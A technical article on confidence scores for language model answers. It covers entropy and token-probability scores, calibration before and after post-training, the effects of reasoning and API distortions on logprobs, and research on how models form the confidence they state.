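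With three or more options, adding the entropy condition can change decisions. Suppose software requires a top probability of at least 0.7 and an entropy score of at least 0.3. It accepts an answer with probabilities 0.7, 0.3 and 0, which has an entropy score of 0.44, but rejects one with 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15, which scores 0.25. If the probabilities are calibrated, both answers have a 70% chance of being right, so the software rejects an answer that is as likely to be right as the one it accepts. If they are miscalibrated, the combined rule could work better than a threshold on the top probability alone. Even then, both conditions test the same three probabilities, so an answer that passes both hasn't been confirmed by two sources.

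Agreement among several computed scores is equally weak evidence. The top probability, the margin and the entropy all come from one run of the model on one input, as Kalita and Singh note about image classifiers. If the model is confidently wrong, all three will indicate high confidence.

The score adds information only if predictions made from the token probabilities and the score together are better than predictions made from the probabilities alone. A chart showing that high-confidence answers are right more often doesn't make this comparison. The score in the worked example would produce such a chart because it contains 0.091 bits of information about whether the answer is right, even though it adds nothing to the probabilities.

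Kalita and Singh tested a score that isn't computed from a single set of probabilities. To compute this stability score, they rerun a classifier on slightly altered copies of an image, such as a rotated or blurred one, and record how often the predicted label stays the same. Stability had an average correlation of 0.55 with the gap between the two highest raw scores, but this fell to 0.07 after they accounted for the top probability. Adding stability to a statistical model that already had the top probability and the gap changed the model's performance by only 0.001. They also prove that such a score adds nothing if, among images with the same raw scores, the altered copies behave alike for right and wrong predictions.

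The stability score could have added information because it uses new runs of the classifier, and it did help on some images with added noise. A confidence computed from a single set of probabilities uses no new evidence. If a developer trains a second model to decide which answers to trust and gives it both the probabilities and the confidence, the confidence therefore adds no information beyond what the probabilities already contain.

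### Checking that the score is a function of the probabilities

A field called "confidence" might not be computed from token probabilities. Box (2026), for instance, computes confidence scores for data extracted from documents by comparing several model responses, so the proof doesn't apply to these scores.

A developer can check whether a score depends only on token probabilities by recomputing it from them over many responses. Snowflake's published example matches the entropy formula to ten decimal places, which is strong evidence for that formula because such a close match is very unlikely to happen by chance. If none of the formulas a developer tries reproduces a score, the score may depend on something besides the probabilities, or it may use a formula the developer hasn't tried. Two responses with identical probabilities and clearly different scores would prove that the score depends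 on something else.

The check should use probabilities rather than raw scores. Adding 5 to every option's raw score raises the highest raw score by 5 but leaves the probabilities unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between raw scores. A confidence based on the highest raw score therefore isn't a function of the probabilities and could in principle add information to them. In Kalita and Singh's tests, the highest raw score used alone was a worse guide than the top probability, with an AUROC of 0.804 against 0.876. That result doesn't show whether using both would have helped.

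### When the reader doesn't have the probabilities

The proof assumes that the reader has all the probabilities that went into the score. This holds for Jev's choice questions, which return every option's probability, as Willison notes. For a yes/no question, the probability of "yes" is enough, because the probability of "no" is one minus that number. Willison (2026), in *Release*, gives an example from OpenAI's Decisions API, a service similar to Jev, which returned a probability of 0.0 when asked whether a photo of pelicans contained any mammals.

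Other services return less information. Extend's *Confidence Scores* describes a service that extracts values from documents and can attach to each value a single number "based on token probabilities". That number is informative to a user who doesn't have the probabilities themselves. Extend is phasing out these scores, and recent versions of one of its extraction tools return an empty value instead. Microsoft returns log probabilities for transcribed speech only with four named models and one response format.

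In the worked example, a user in this position goes from having 0.189 bits of information about whether the statement is true to having 0.280 bits. That is all the information the probability contained, but the user can recover it only because there are two options. With three options, a user who has the answer and an entropy score of 0.37 can't tell whether the probability is split evenly between two options or one option has a 77% chance.

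An API may also return only the most likely tokens. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, and the API shows that "Canberra" has a probability of 0.92 and "Sydney" 0.06. The user can't see how the remaining 2% is distributed. If it all belongs to one token, the entropy is 0.47 bits, and if it is spread evenly over the rest of the vocabulary, the entropy is 0.80 bits. A confidence score based on the full entropy would therefore show roughly how widely the 2% is spread. Only testing can show whether this helps predict if "Canberra" is right.

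Rounding creates a much smaller gap of the same kind. If Jev uses entropy, the confidence in its quick-start response slightly narrows the range of possible values for the unrounded probabilities. But the probabilities are rounded to three decimal places, so the top one is already known to within 0.0005, and a difference that small wouldn't matter for any realistic decision.

In all these cases, the user learns something new from the score only because the service has withheld or truncated the probabilities. The data processing inequality still applies, so the score contains no more information about the outcome than the full probabilities do. If a provider can return only one of the two, the full probabilities are the more informative choice.

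### When the reader can't make full use of the probabilities

The premise about the best possible prediction does not account for how hard that prediction is to make. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate this with the example of an encrypted message. The message has the same mutual information with the sender's plans as the original text, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. It is nearly useless to anyone without that power. Decrypting it creates no information in the standard sense, but makes the message far more useful to them.

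They therefore define information relative to a set of predictors $\mathcal{V}$, which contains the prediction methods available to a particular reader. The quantity $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid P)$ is the lowest average penalty that any method in the set can achieve when predicting $Y$ from $P$, where the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the method gave to what actually happened. $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$ is the lowest penalty without $P$. The usable information, also called $\mathcal{V}$-information, is the difference:

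$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(P \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid P)$$

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible method, this measure equals ordinary mutual information. If it contains fewer, the data processing inequality can fail, and computation can "create usable information", as Xu and colleagues put it. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) calls the measure "observer-relative", meaning that the same data can contain different amounts of usable information for different readers.

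In the worked example, suppose a developer uses logistic regression, a simple statistical method, to predict whether answers are right, with the probability of "yes" as the only input. As that probability goes from 0.1 to 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, the chance of a right answer falls from 0.9 to 0.6, stays there, and then returns to 0.9. Logistic regression can't represent this pattern because its prediction can only rise or only fall as an input increases. The best it can do is predict a 0.75 chance for every answer, so the probability contains no usable information for this method.

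If the developer adds $C$ as an input, the method can predict 90% when the score is 0.8 and 60% when it is 0.2. The usable information increases from 0 to 0.091 bits. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) defines a conditional version of the measure, which is the usable information that one variable adds when a reader already has another. For this developer, the usable conditional information in the score is 0.091 bits, while the ordinary conditional mutual information remains zero.

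So adding a computed confidence to a second model can improve its predictions without violating the inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that a feature computed from the data doesn't create new information and can only make existing information more usable. The developer in the example could get the same 0.091 bits by calculating $|2p - 1|$ or by using a more flexible method, such as a decision tree that treats each range of probabilities separately.

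Computing power is rarely an obstacle here. Calculating the entropy of 255 probabilities takes 255 logarithms and some basic arithmetic, which any software that can read an API response can do almost instantly. Decrypting a message without the key, by contrast, can be practically impossible. The objection is stronger for a person reading a long list of probabilities on a screen, who can't estimate their entropy by eye.

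A shortage of labelled examples is a more practical limitation. The best prediction from $P$ depends on how often answers with those probabilities are right, which a developer has to learn from data. Turgeman and Tirer studied this limitation for a classifier that sorts points into two overlapping groups by estimating the centre of each group from $N$ labelled examples and assigning each new point to the nearer centre. They proved that, when the points have many dimensions and both groups have the same number of examples, suitably reducing the number of dimensions lowers the error rate for every finite $N$.

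With 1,000 dimensions and 50 examples per group, their formula gives the classifier an error rate of about 14% on the original points and about 4% after a reduction to 100 dimensions. This assumes the groups are far enough apart that the error rate could be 2.3% if the true centres were known. Both rates approach 2.3% as the number of examples grows. The reduction in their proof removes only noise and keeps everything that separates the groups, which an arbitrary summary wouldn't do.

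A developer with 50 labelled messages and a question with 255 options has far too little data to learn how correctness depends on all 255 probabilities, but can fit one threshold to a summary of them, such as entropy. Using the summary could well lead to better decisions. But the developer can compute it from the probabilities, and can also try the top probability and the margin to see which summary works best on the labelled messages.

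A provider's score can also contain knowledge that the user lacks. Suppose a provider used results like Islam's, in which only 44% of answers scored around 0.65 were right, to convert a raw 0.65 into a reported confidence of 0.44. Because the conversion would be a fixed function, the reported confidence would add nothing for a user who already knew how often answers at 0.65 were right, but a user with no labelled messages would learn this from it. The provider could share the same knowledge by publishing the conversion once, after which the individual scores would again add nothing. Normalised entropy contains no such knowledge, because its formula is the same for every model and every set of messages.

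### Reporting a summary for convenience

A provider can have good reasons to report a score that adds no information. A single number is easier to sort by than a list of probabilities, particularly in a database, where Snowflake's model may process a whole table in one query. If the provider computes the score, every team also gets the same formula, and none of them has to write or test the code for it.

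These advantages depend on users knowing what the number is. Users who know that Snowflake's 0.976 is an entropy score can set a suitable threshold and won't read it as a 97.6% chance that the document is an invoice. The model's probability for that is 99.6%. Otherwise, they may set the wrong threshold, mistake the score for a probability, or count it as support for the model's probability.

Convenience is also a poor reason to store only the score, because a company that keeps the probabilities can compute any confidence score from them later, including one corrected for miscalibration. When there are three or more options, it generally can't recover the probabilities from an entropy score alone, so it couldn't switch to the top probability if that predicted the model's mistakes better.

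## What token probabilities can and cannot reveal

Confidence computed from token probabilities can't predict mistakes any better than the probabilities themselves. Those probabilities measure how likely a piece of text is to come next. When most of a model's training text on a subject is correct, the likely continuation of a question is often the right answer, so a more probable answer is also more likely to be correct.

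The probability a model gives its answer can closely match how often it is right, but not in every model. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compared two OpenAI models on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. When GPT-4 gave its chosen option a probability of about 0.96, it was right 93% of the time. The older GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time when it gave a similar probability.

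### Why pretraining favours calibration

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a model gives an answer a probability of 0.7 in situations where the text continues that way 60% of the time. Its average penalty is $-0.6 \ln 0.7 - 0.4 \ln 0.3 = 0.696$. Lowering the probability to 0.6 reduces the average penalty to its minimum, 0.673.

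Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a more general version of this argument. Take a group of texts to which the model gives a total probability $q$, and which make up a share $a$ of the training text. Multiply the probability of every text in the group by $s$, then rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The average penalty changes by

$$\ln(1 - q + sq) - a \ln s$$

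The slope of this expression at $s = 1$ is $q - a$, so a small change in $s$ would lower the penalty unless $q$ equals $a$. A model flexible enough to make such changes should finish pretraining with $q$ close to $a$.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extend the argument from tokens to meanings. A model that replies in full sentences has to adjust its first token, before the word "Paris" appears, to make a "Paris" answer less likely. They therefore expect calibration when a model can predict, before it writes anything, how likely it is to give each answer. In more than 650 experiments, they drew 50 replies to each question, grouped them by meaning and used the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Base models, which have had only pretraining, were nearly always well calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a sentence.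 Small base models did about as well as large ones, so size alone may not explain the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

### One answer in several wordings

A model marking an essay out of ten might give "7" a probability of 0.40, "8" 0.35 and "eight" 0.25. The most probable token is "7", but the most probable mark is eight, because "8" and "eight" have a combined probability of 0.60. A confidence score based on the top token alone would be 0.40 for a mark of seven, instead of 0.60 for a mark of eight.

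*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) named this problem. One of its examples asks what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use, and the options include "whirlpool bath" and "puddle". "Whirlpool bath" is the only sensible option, but it loses probability to "bathtub", a more common way to express much the same idea. "Puddle" can then receive a higher probability than "whirlpool bath".

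One way to keep rare wordings from being at a disadvantage is to divide each option's probability by the probability it has after a neutral prompt such as "the answer is:". The ratio shows how much the question raised the option's probability. With the largest GPT-3 model, this method increased accuracy from 61.0% to 66.7% on a set of common-sense questions, but reduced it from 57.6% to 53.5% on a test of choosing how a passage continues. The ratio can exceed 1, so it can't serve as a probability of being right.

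Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out when competition between wordings can change a model's choice. If "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35, only 0.10 remains for all other text. Even if all of that belonged to synonyms of "puddle", the combined probability of "puddle" and its synonyms would be 0.45, still below 0.55. When the researchers listed the options in the prompt and added two worked examples, competition could have changed at most 5% of the choices made by models trained to follow instructions.

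Competition is therefore a minor problem for the choice of answer in a well-designed multiple-choice prompt, but the confidence in that answer is less reliable. In the example, the total probability of "whirlpool bath" and its synonyms could be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.65. The range can be much wider in free text, where no list of options narrows the wording.

A low token probability is easy to misdiagnose. In *How do logprobs work for chat completion API (for GPT-4.1)*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer asks why the plain token "8" has such a low probability when the model keeps answering 8. The listed alternatives include "eight", "acht" and "ocho", but every probability in the list is below 2 in 100 million. A reply suggests that the developer read the list for the wrong position in the output.

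### Doubt about a word that doesn't matter

In longer answers, much of the uncertainty can be about phrasing. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and wrongly answers "The capital is Sydney", giving the four words probabilities of 0.75, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.99. The product is 0.53 and the geometric mean is 0.86, both below the 0.99 for "Sydney" because the other words were less probable. A post in the forum thread *Confidence score for prompt response* describes the same effect when a model picks an improbable "and" instead of "the".

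Extra words in an answer can lower its mean token probability and make a model look more cautious than it is. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, tested a Mistral model before and after training on example conversations. Its answers grew from about three tokens to about ten, and fewer of its wrong answers had a geometric mean token probability of at least 0.95, because words such as "The" and "is" pulled the mean down. At a threshold of 0.80, confident wrong answers were slightly more common than before training.

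Length can also account for much of a score's apparent success. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) examined a method that filters chains of reasoning by the confidence of their tokens. Much of what the filter detected in these chains was their length, which a developer could measure by counting tokens.

### Several good answers, or ignorance

A model asked to name any Australian city might give Sydney a probability of 0.4, Melbourne 0.3, Brisbane 0.2 and Perth 0.1. It might give the same probabilities when asked which of these cities an obscure painter was born in. All four answers to the first question are right, but a calibrated model's most probable answer to the second has a 40% chance of being right.

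When the token probabilities are the same, no formula based on them can distinguish a model that is guessing from one that is choosing among several good answers. A developer therefore has to know whether the question allows more than one good answer. A threshold that stops the model from guessing a person's birthplace would also block "Sydney" when the model is asked to name a city.

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times and got three different dates, all wrong. A model cannot work out a birthday from other facts, so a calibrated model that has never seen the date should spread its probability over the whole year, and the low probability of any date it gives then correctly indicates that it does not know the answer.

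When several answers are equally good, a high probability also reflects a habit of picking one of them rather than knowledge, since there is no single right answer to know. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) asked models to choose among options with specified probabilities and measured the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the requested and actual probability of any set of options. For OLMo 2, a model whose developers have released every stage of its training, the distance grew from 0.236 after pretraining to 0.442 after the final stage. For a fair coin flip, a distance of 0.442 would mean giving one side a probability of 0.942.

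### A falsehood that people often repeat

Pretraining calibrates a model to its training text, and that text isn't always true. Suppose 80% of the passages that say how much of the brain people use repeat the myth that they use only 10%. A model that gives "10" a probability of 0.8 matches the text perfectly and gets the lowest possible penalty in training, but its most likely answer is false. Sampling more answers wouldn't expose the mistake, because most of them would repeat it.

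Kalai and colleagues list errors copied from training text as one cause of false answers, but add that later training removes some common misconceptions. Even a model that is well calibrated on average can make these errors. It can be right on 80% of all the questions where its top probability is 0.8 and still be wrong every time it repeats a particular myth.

### What later training does

After pretraining, developers usually train a model further to follow instructions and give answers people want. This post-training often starts with example answers, which the model learns to predict with the same kind of penalty as in pretraining. Preference tuning then makes answers people prefer more probable than ones they reject, and reinforcement learning rewards the model for good answers.

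Pretraining favours probabilities that match the frequencies in the text, whereas reinforcement learning that rewards only right answers favours putting all the probability on the most likely answer. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, for example, the model does best by always guessing heads. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that many tests of language models add to this pressure because "I don't know" scores zero, the same as a wrong answer.

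The best-known evidence is OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which plotted the model's calibration on multiple-choice questions before and after reinforcement learning. The plots, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that the pretrained model was well calibrated and the later one was not. The report covered only GPT-4, which is now several generations old.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, made the comparison for six newer open models. They used MMLU, a test with four options per question, and computed ECE from the probabilities of all four. They ran each instruction-tuned model with and without the chat format to separate the format's effect from that of training.

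| Model | Base model's ECE | Instruction-tuned, plain prompt | Instruction-tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |
| **Average** | **0.062** | **0.193** | **0.220** |

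Average accuracy rose from 68% to 73% between the first column and the last, while the models' probabilities became less trustworthy. The training caused most of this decline in calibration, and the chat format added a little. Within each family, calibration declined less in the larger model.

Huang and colleagues found a similar change in short written answers to factual questions. In five pairs of models, wrong answers with a geometric mean token probability of at least 0.95 became many times more common after post-training. The exact counts differ between their tables, but all show a large increase. Confident right answers also became more common, but the share of confident answers that were wrong still rose.

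It is less clear which stage of training harms calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues found that a Mistral model stayed fairly well calibrated after training on example answers and became clearly miscalibrated after preference tuning. This fits their theory, which predicts calibration only when training uses the same kind of penalty as pretraining. But Huang and colleagues followed a Llama model through its training and found that confident errors increased after training on example answers, then increased again with preference tuning and reinforcement learning. The theory covers only questions like those in the training data, which might explain the early increase.

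A higher expected calibration error (ECE) alone doesn't show that the probabilities have lost information, since a developer can correct scores that are inflated but still in the right order.

### When the reasoning has already settled the answer

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. If the reasoning ends with "so the total is 42", the answer "42" is almost certain to follow, whether or not it is right. The probability of the answer $y$ to a question $x$ is an average over all the reasoning $r$ that the model might have written:

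$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, r)$$

When a model reasons before answering, the token probability of its final answer is conditional on the reasoning it happened to write in that response. Suppose a model works through a problem ten times, reaches 42 in six runs and 36 in four, and gives the final number a probability of 0.99 each time. The 0.99 in any one response overstates the chance that the model answers 42, which is only about 0.6.

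In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) measured the effect in models that take both images and text. They used the prediction rejection ratio, which is 1 when a score ranks all right answers above wrong ones and about 0 when the ranking is random. On visual maths problems, asking Qwen3-VL-8B to reason raised its accuracy from 64% to 70%, but the ratio for the answer's joint probability fell from 0.43 to 0.22. A version trained to reason was right 80% of the time, but its ratio was 0.01, so ranking its answers by probability was almost no better than ranking them at random.

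To test the cause, they took 3,900 responses to questions about pictures in which the reasoning mentioned the final answer. They blanked out every mention and recalculated the probability of the same answer. The ratio rose from 0.14 to 0.48, close to the 0.50 the model achieved without reasoning. Blanking out the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21, so the mentions caused most of the damage on these questions. The test was less conclusive on the maths problems, because removing random tokens also made the ranking much worse.

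Text-only models also settle on an answer before they state it. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) tracked the probability of the final answer through models' reasoning on maths and other problems. With gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, this probability was mostly close to 0 or 1, and often moved from one to the other within a single sentence. gemma-4-26B-A4B-it often reached its final answer after 13–23% of its reasoning. Text-only models are therefore also likely to give their answer token a probability near 1, but these results don't show that their probabilities lose as much ranking power as those Welch and colleagues measured.

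Sampling many responses avoids this problem but can give a confidence that is too low. Nakkiran and colleagues had base models reason about school maths problems and sampled 50 answers to each. The most common answer was almost always right, yet its share of the answers was well below 100%.

### Distortions in the numbers that APIs return

The logprobs a developer receives can differ from those the model computed. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) tested services available through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers. Among those that returned logprobs, Azure and Fireworks AI gave the five most likely tokens, xAI eight and the others 20. A token missing from the list is at most as probable as the last one listed, but its exact probability is unknown. Truncation also makes it harder to correct for probability being split between wordings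 of the same answer. If "8", "eight" and two variants with a capital or a space take four of the five places, only one other mark can appear.

Token probabilities also vary between identical requests. Chauvin and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 the letter "x" over two weeks, and the logprobs fluctuated around an average. Providers process requests in batches and on different machines, which changes how small rounding errors build up. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the top token's probability varies much more with BF16, a 16-bit number format, than with 32-bit numbers. Fu (2026) found in *Beyond Reproducibility* that the variation matters most for probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 and is much smaller near 0 and 1. Averaging the results of several requests helps when a score falls close to a threshold.

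Averaging can't help if the provider changes the model. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 services every hour for more than four months and detected 37 suspected changes. A threshold that worked in June may therefore need retesting by October, even if the model's name hasn't changed.

Some other distortions are known only from developers' posts on OpenAI's forum. In *Truncated probability value returned by GPT4.1*, one user reports that the API leaves out special tokens, such as those that end a reply, and rescales the rest. If that is right, a model that gave "yes" 0.3, "no" 0.2 and a special token 0.5 would appear to give "yes" 0.6. The user also says that the 20 returned probabilities can add up to more than 1. This seems harmless, since the total in a list from another thread exceeds 1 by only about 3 billionths.

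The same user reports that newer models' logprobs are coarsely rounded, and figures in the other thread support this. GPT-4.1 gave "no" 90.465% and "yes" 9.535% when asked whether a cashew apple is a berry. The logprobs of the two answers differ by 2.25 to six decimal places, and those of GPT-4o, an older model, differ by 0.75. Such round differences suggest that the raw scores come in steps, perhaps of an eighth. A yes/no answer could then have a probability of 89.3%, 90.5% or 91.5% but nothing in between, so most of the decimals would be meaningless and ties would be common. Changing the prompt's layout had a much larger effect than the rounding, moving GPT-4.1's probability from 90.5% to 99.8%.

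The developer who started the thread about truncated values wanted ten decimal places from GPT-4.1 but kept getting figures such as 0.9975 and 0.35. The prompt had asked the model to write a probability in its answer, so these figures were verbalised confidence, not logprobs, and more precise logprobs would not have changed them.

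## Confidence the model states in its text

A stated confidence $c$ usually comes from a later output distribution than the answer did, one that depends on the answer $a$ and the request for a figure $r$ as well as on the question $x$:

$$P(c \mid x, a, r)$$

A model could assign a probability of 0.92 to "Canberra" as the answer to one question and to "Ottawa" as the answer to another, then state 95% confidence in one answer and 70% in the other.

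Verbalised confidence therefore doesn't satisfy the first premise of the proof, which requires the same probabilities always to give the same score. Greedy decoding makes the stated confidence a fixed function of the preceding text, but two texts whose answers have equal probabilities can still lead to different stated confidences. The stated confidence can add information to the answer's probabilities, but it can also vary for reasons unrelated to whether the answer is right.

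### Asking for a figure

*Read Your Own Mind* (Podolak and Verma, 2025) uses a typical prompt, with instructions to answer trivia questions and add a confidence between 0% and 100%, and the advice "Try not to overestimate your confidence". Asked where the Fitzwilliam Museum is, DeepSeek R1-32B, an open model that reasons before it answers, considered Oxford, rejected it and finished with "Final Answer: Cambridge. Confidence: 95%".

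Other prompts ask for confidence at a different time or in a different form. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) shows the model a question with its earlier answer and has it pick one of ten phrases, from "No chance" (0–10%) to "Almost certain" (90–100%). A numeric version asks for a whole number from 0 to 100 and adds "do NOT leave a space before the first digit", because a space could change which tokens the model writes. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) asks for a rating before the model has attempted the problem, so the rating is a forecast rather than a judgement on an answer.

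Some prompts ask for several probabilities. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, had models give several guesses with a probability for each. Wang, Ma and Liu (2025), in *Don't Miss the Forest for the Trees*, ask for a probability for every possible answer. When the question is open-ended, "None of the above" covers the answers not listed.

According to Yang, Tsai and Yamada (2024), in *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs*, the reliability of stated figures depends strongly on how the prompt asks for them. The effect was small when Kumaran and colleagues put trivia questions to Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, with three different prompts:

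| What the prompt asks for | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| One of ten phrases | 0.12 | 0.71 |
| A whole number from 0 to 100 | 0.16 | 0.73 |
| A single digit from 0 to 9 | 0.17 | 0.68 |

The benefit of asking for a full distribution instead of one figure was much larger in some of the tests by Wang, Ma and Liu. On a set of hard medical questions, where GPT-4.1 got about 40% right, it cut the ECE from 0.564 to 0.290 and raised the AUROC from 0.551 to 0.656. On an easier medical exam, the AUROC rose from 0.679 to 0.812, but the ECE got slightly worse. In a test with a smaller model, these prompts also led to the longest replies, so some of the benefit may come from extra reasoning.

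Instructions in the prompt can also raise or lower the confidence a model states. Miao and Ungar added notes to their prompt that called for different levels of confidence, and obtained figures below 25% and above 75% for the same question.

### Early attempts at calibrated figures

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) wrote in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* that, to their knowledge, they were the first to show a language model stating calibrated confidence in its own answers. They credit Gwern Branwen with an earlier demonstration in which GPT-3 stated its confidence on simple trivia questions.

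"Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words" describes training the largest GPT-3 model on about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems. Each example contained a question, GPT-3's answer and, as the confidence label, GPT-3's percentage accuracy on that type of question. Some examples get a poor label this way. If GPT-3 usually failed at multiplying two-digit numbers, for instance, its answer to 10 × 10 would get a low confidence even though the problem is easy. But the method needs no judgement about individual answers, and it gives the model a range of percentages to learn from.

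Lin and colleagues then tested the model on problems unlike those in its training. They measured the mean squared error, which is the average squared difference between the model's confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower values are better.

| Score | Questions with several right answers | Multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage | 0.220 | 0.155 |
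| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.374 | 0.104 |
| The same figure for every question | 0.341 | 0.153 |

Token probabilities did badly in the first column because it includes questions with dozens of correct answers, such as "Name any prime number below 208". On multiplication and division, they were a better measure of confidence than the stated percentage, which did no better than giving every answer the same confidence.

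The trained model seemed to produce a percentage only if that exact figure had appeared in its training. When Lin and colleagues used words instead of numbers, labels such as "john" and "sam" worked very slightly better than "lowest" to "highest". The model apparently learned what the labels meant from the training examples, regardless of their ordinary English meanings.

They also checked whether GPT-3 had merely learned that some sums look hard. A simple statistical model that used the number of digits, the operation and the number format did clearly worse than stated confidence on multiplication and division, with an error of 0.177 against 0.127. But it almost matched stated confidence on questions with several answers, with an error of 0.297 against 0.290, so on those questions GPT-3 could have been largely judging how difficult the question looked. However, 50 examples in the prompt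 worked nearly as well as the full training, which suggests that GPT-3 already had much of the information it needed.

A year later, Tian and colleagues found that some chat models, without special training, could state confidence figures when asked that were better calibrated than probabilities estimated from ten sampled answers. Ten samples give only a rough estimate, since an answer with a true probability of 0.5 will often appear in three or four of them, or in six or seven. The models had also been trained on human feedback, which often makes token probabilities less well calibrated. The result made asking models for a figure popular, particularly where an API returned no logprobs.

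### Where the figure takes shape

Kumaran and colleagues investigated how a model arrives at the confidence it states. The model might compute a confidence only when it reaches the request for one, or it might compute one while processing the answer, store it, and retrieve it when the request comes.

Their prompt contained the question, the answer, a line break, more than a hundred tokens of instructions about rating the answer, and a colon, after which Gemma 3 27B wrote its rating. At each token, a language model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, and updates it through a series of layers (62 in Gemma's case). These activations can depend only on earlier text. So if the activations at the line break contain a confidence, the model must have computed it before it processed the instructions to rate the answer. The prompt also told Gemma not to reason, so it couldn't work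 out a rating in writing.

The researchers took 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly, 25 rated "Almost certain" and 25 rated "No chance", and calculated the difference between the two groups' average activations. Adding this difference to the activations at the line break raised the stated confidence on other questions, and subtracting it lowered the confidence. The effect was strongest in layers 21–25 at the line break and in layers 30–35 at the final colon, as one would expect if the model stores its confidence at the line break and retrieves it later. The same change had no effect at the token just after the line break.

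The line break could still contain a summary of the answer, from which the model later works out a confidence. To test this, the researchers replaced the activations at the line break with those from a different question. Activations from a high-confidence question raised the rating of a low-confidence one, and activations from a low-confidence question lowered the rating of a high-confidence one, although the visible question and answer stayed the same. Swaps between questions with similar ratings had much less effect, so the activations must contain something specific to confidence.

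In another experiment, they replaced the answer's tokens with averages, and the stated confidence fell to the lowest class. Restoring the original activations at the line break alone recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring them at the next token recovered none.

Finally, the researchers traced how information about the answer reaches the confidence rating. A model's later tokens draw on earlier ones through attention, which researchers can block between chosen tokens. With a shorter prompt, blocking attention from the final colon to the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than blocking attention to an irrelevant token. Blocking attention from the colon to the line break changed about 21%. The line break drew on the answer, and blocking that link had its greatest effect several layers earlier.

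The evidence that Gemma stores a confidence before it is asked for one is strong, because quite different interventions all point to the same token. The evidence is weaker on how much of the stated confidence comes from that token. Interventions there restored 24% of the confidence or changed 21% of the ratings, so other routes could contribute much of it. Kumaran and colleagues call the stored confidence the dominant route but not the only one. The best support for "dominant" comes from the longer prompt, where blocking all later tokens from drawing on the last token of the answer changed 50% of ratings. Letting only the line break draw on that token reduced this to 20%.

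The model seems to evaluate its answer and form its confidence once the answer is nearly complete. Changing activations at the last answer token affected the confidence rating, but changing them at the first answer token or the token just before the answer did not. The activations at the token just before the answer directly determine the probabilities of the answer's first token.

The researchers found much the same pattern in Qwen 2.5 7B and in Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion parameters. In Magistral, disrupting the line break didn't change the rating, probably because the reasoning text contained the same information in many places. All three models are open and much smaller than the leading commercial models, whose activations outside researchers generally can't inspect.

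### How much of the figure comes from token probabilities

Kumaran and colleagues tested how well logprobs predict the confidence Gemma states in its answers. They used six summaries of each answer's logprobs: the mean, minimum, maximum and variance, and the values for the first and last tokens. Together these explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence, and the minimum explained about 10% by itself. This suggests that stated confidence reflects more than how probable the answer's tokens were.

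Adding the activations at the line break explained a further 38% of the variance. Gemma's stated confidence is therefore mostly not a readout of these six summaries.

The summaries cover only the probabilities of the tokens Gemma wrote, not those of the alternatives, so a measure such as entropy, computed from the full output distribution, might explain more. The method also tested only for linear relationships. Some of the variation in the ratings has little to do with the answer. Gemma rated the same answers once with the instructions at the start of the prompt and once with them at the end, and the two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.63, so one set explains only about 40% of the variance in the other.

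The 38% is also a share of the variance in the stated confidence, not a measure of how well that confidence predicts whether the answer is right. If the model tended to give higher ratings to questions about sport, that would count towards the 38% just as much as a sound check of the answer. Gemma's ratings separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.71, but the mean logprob did better, at 0.75.

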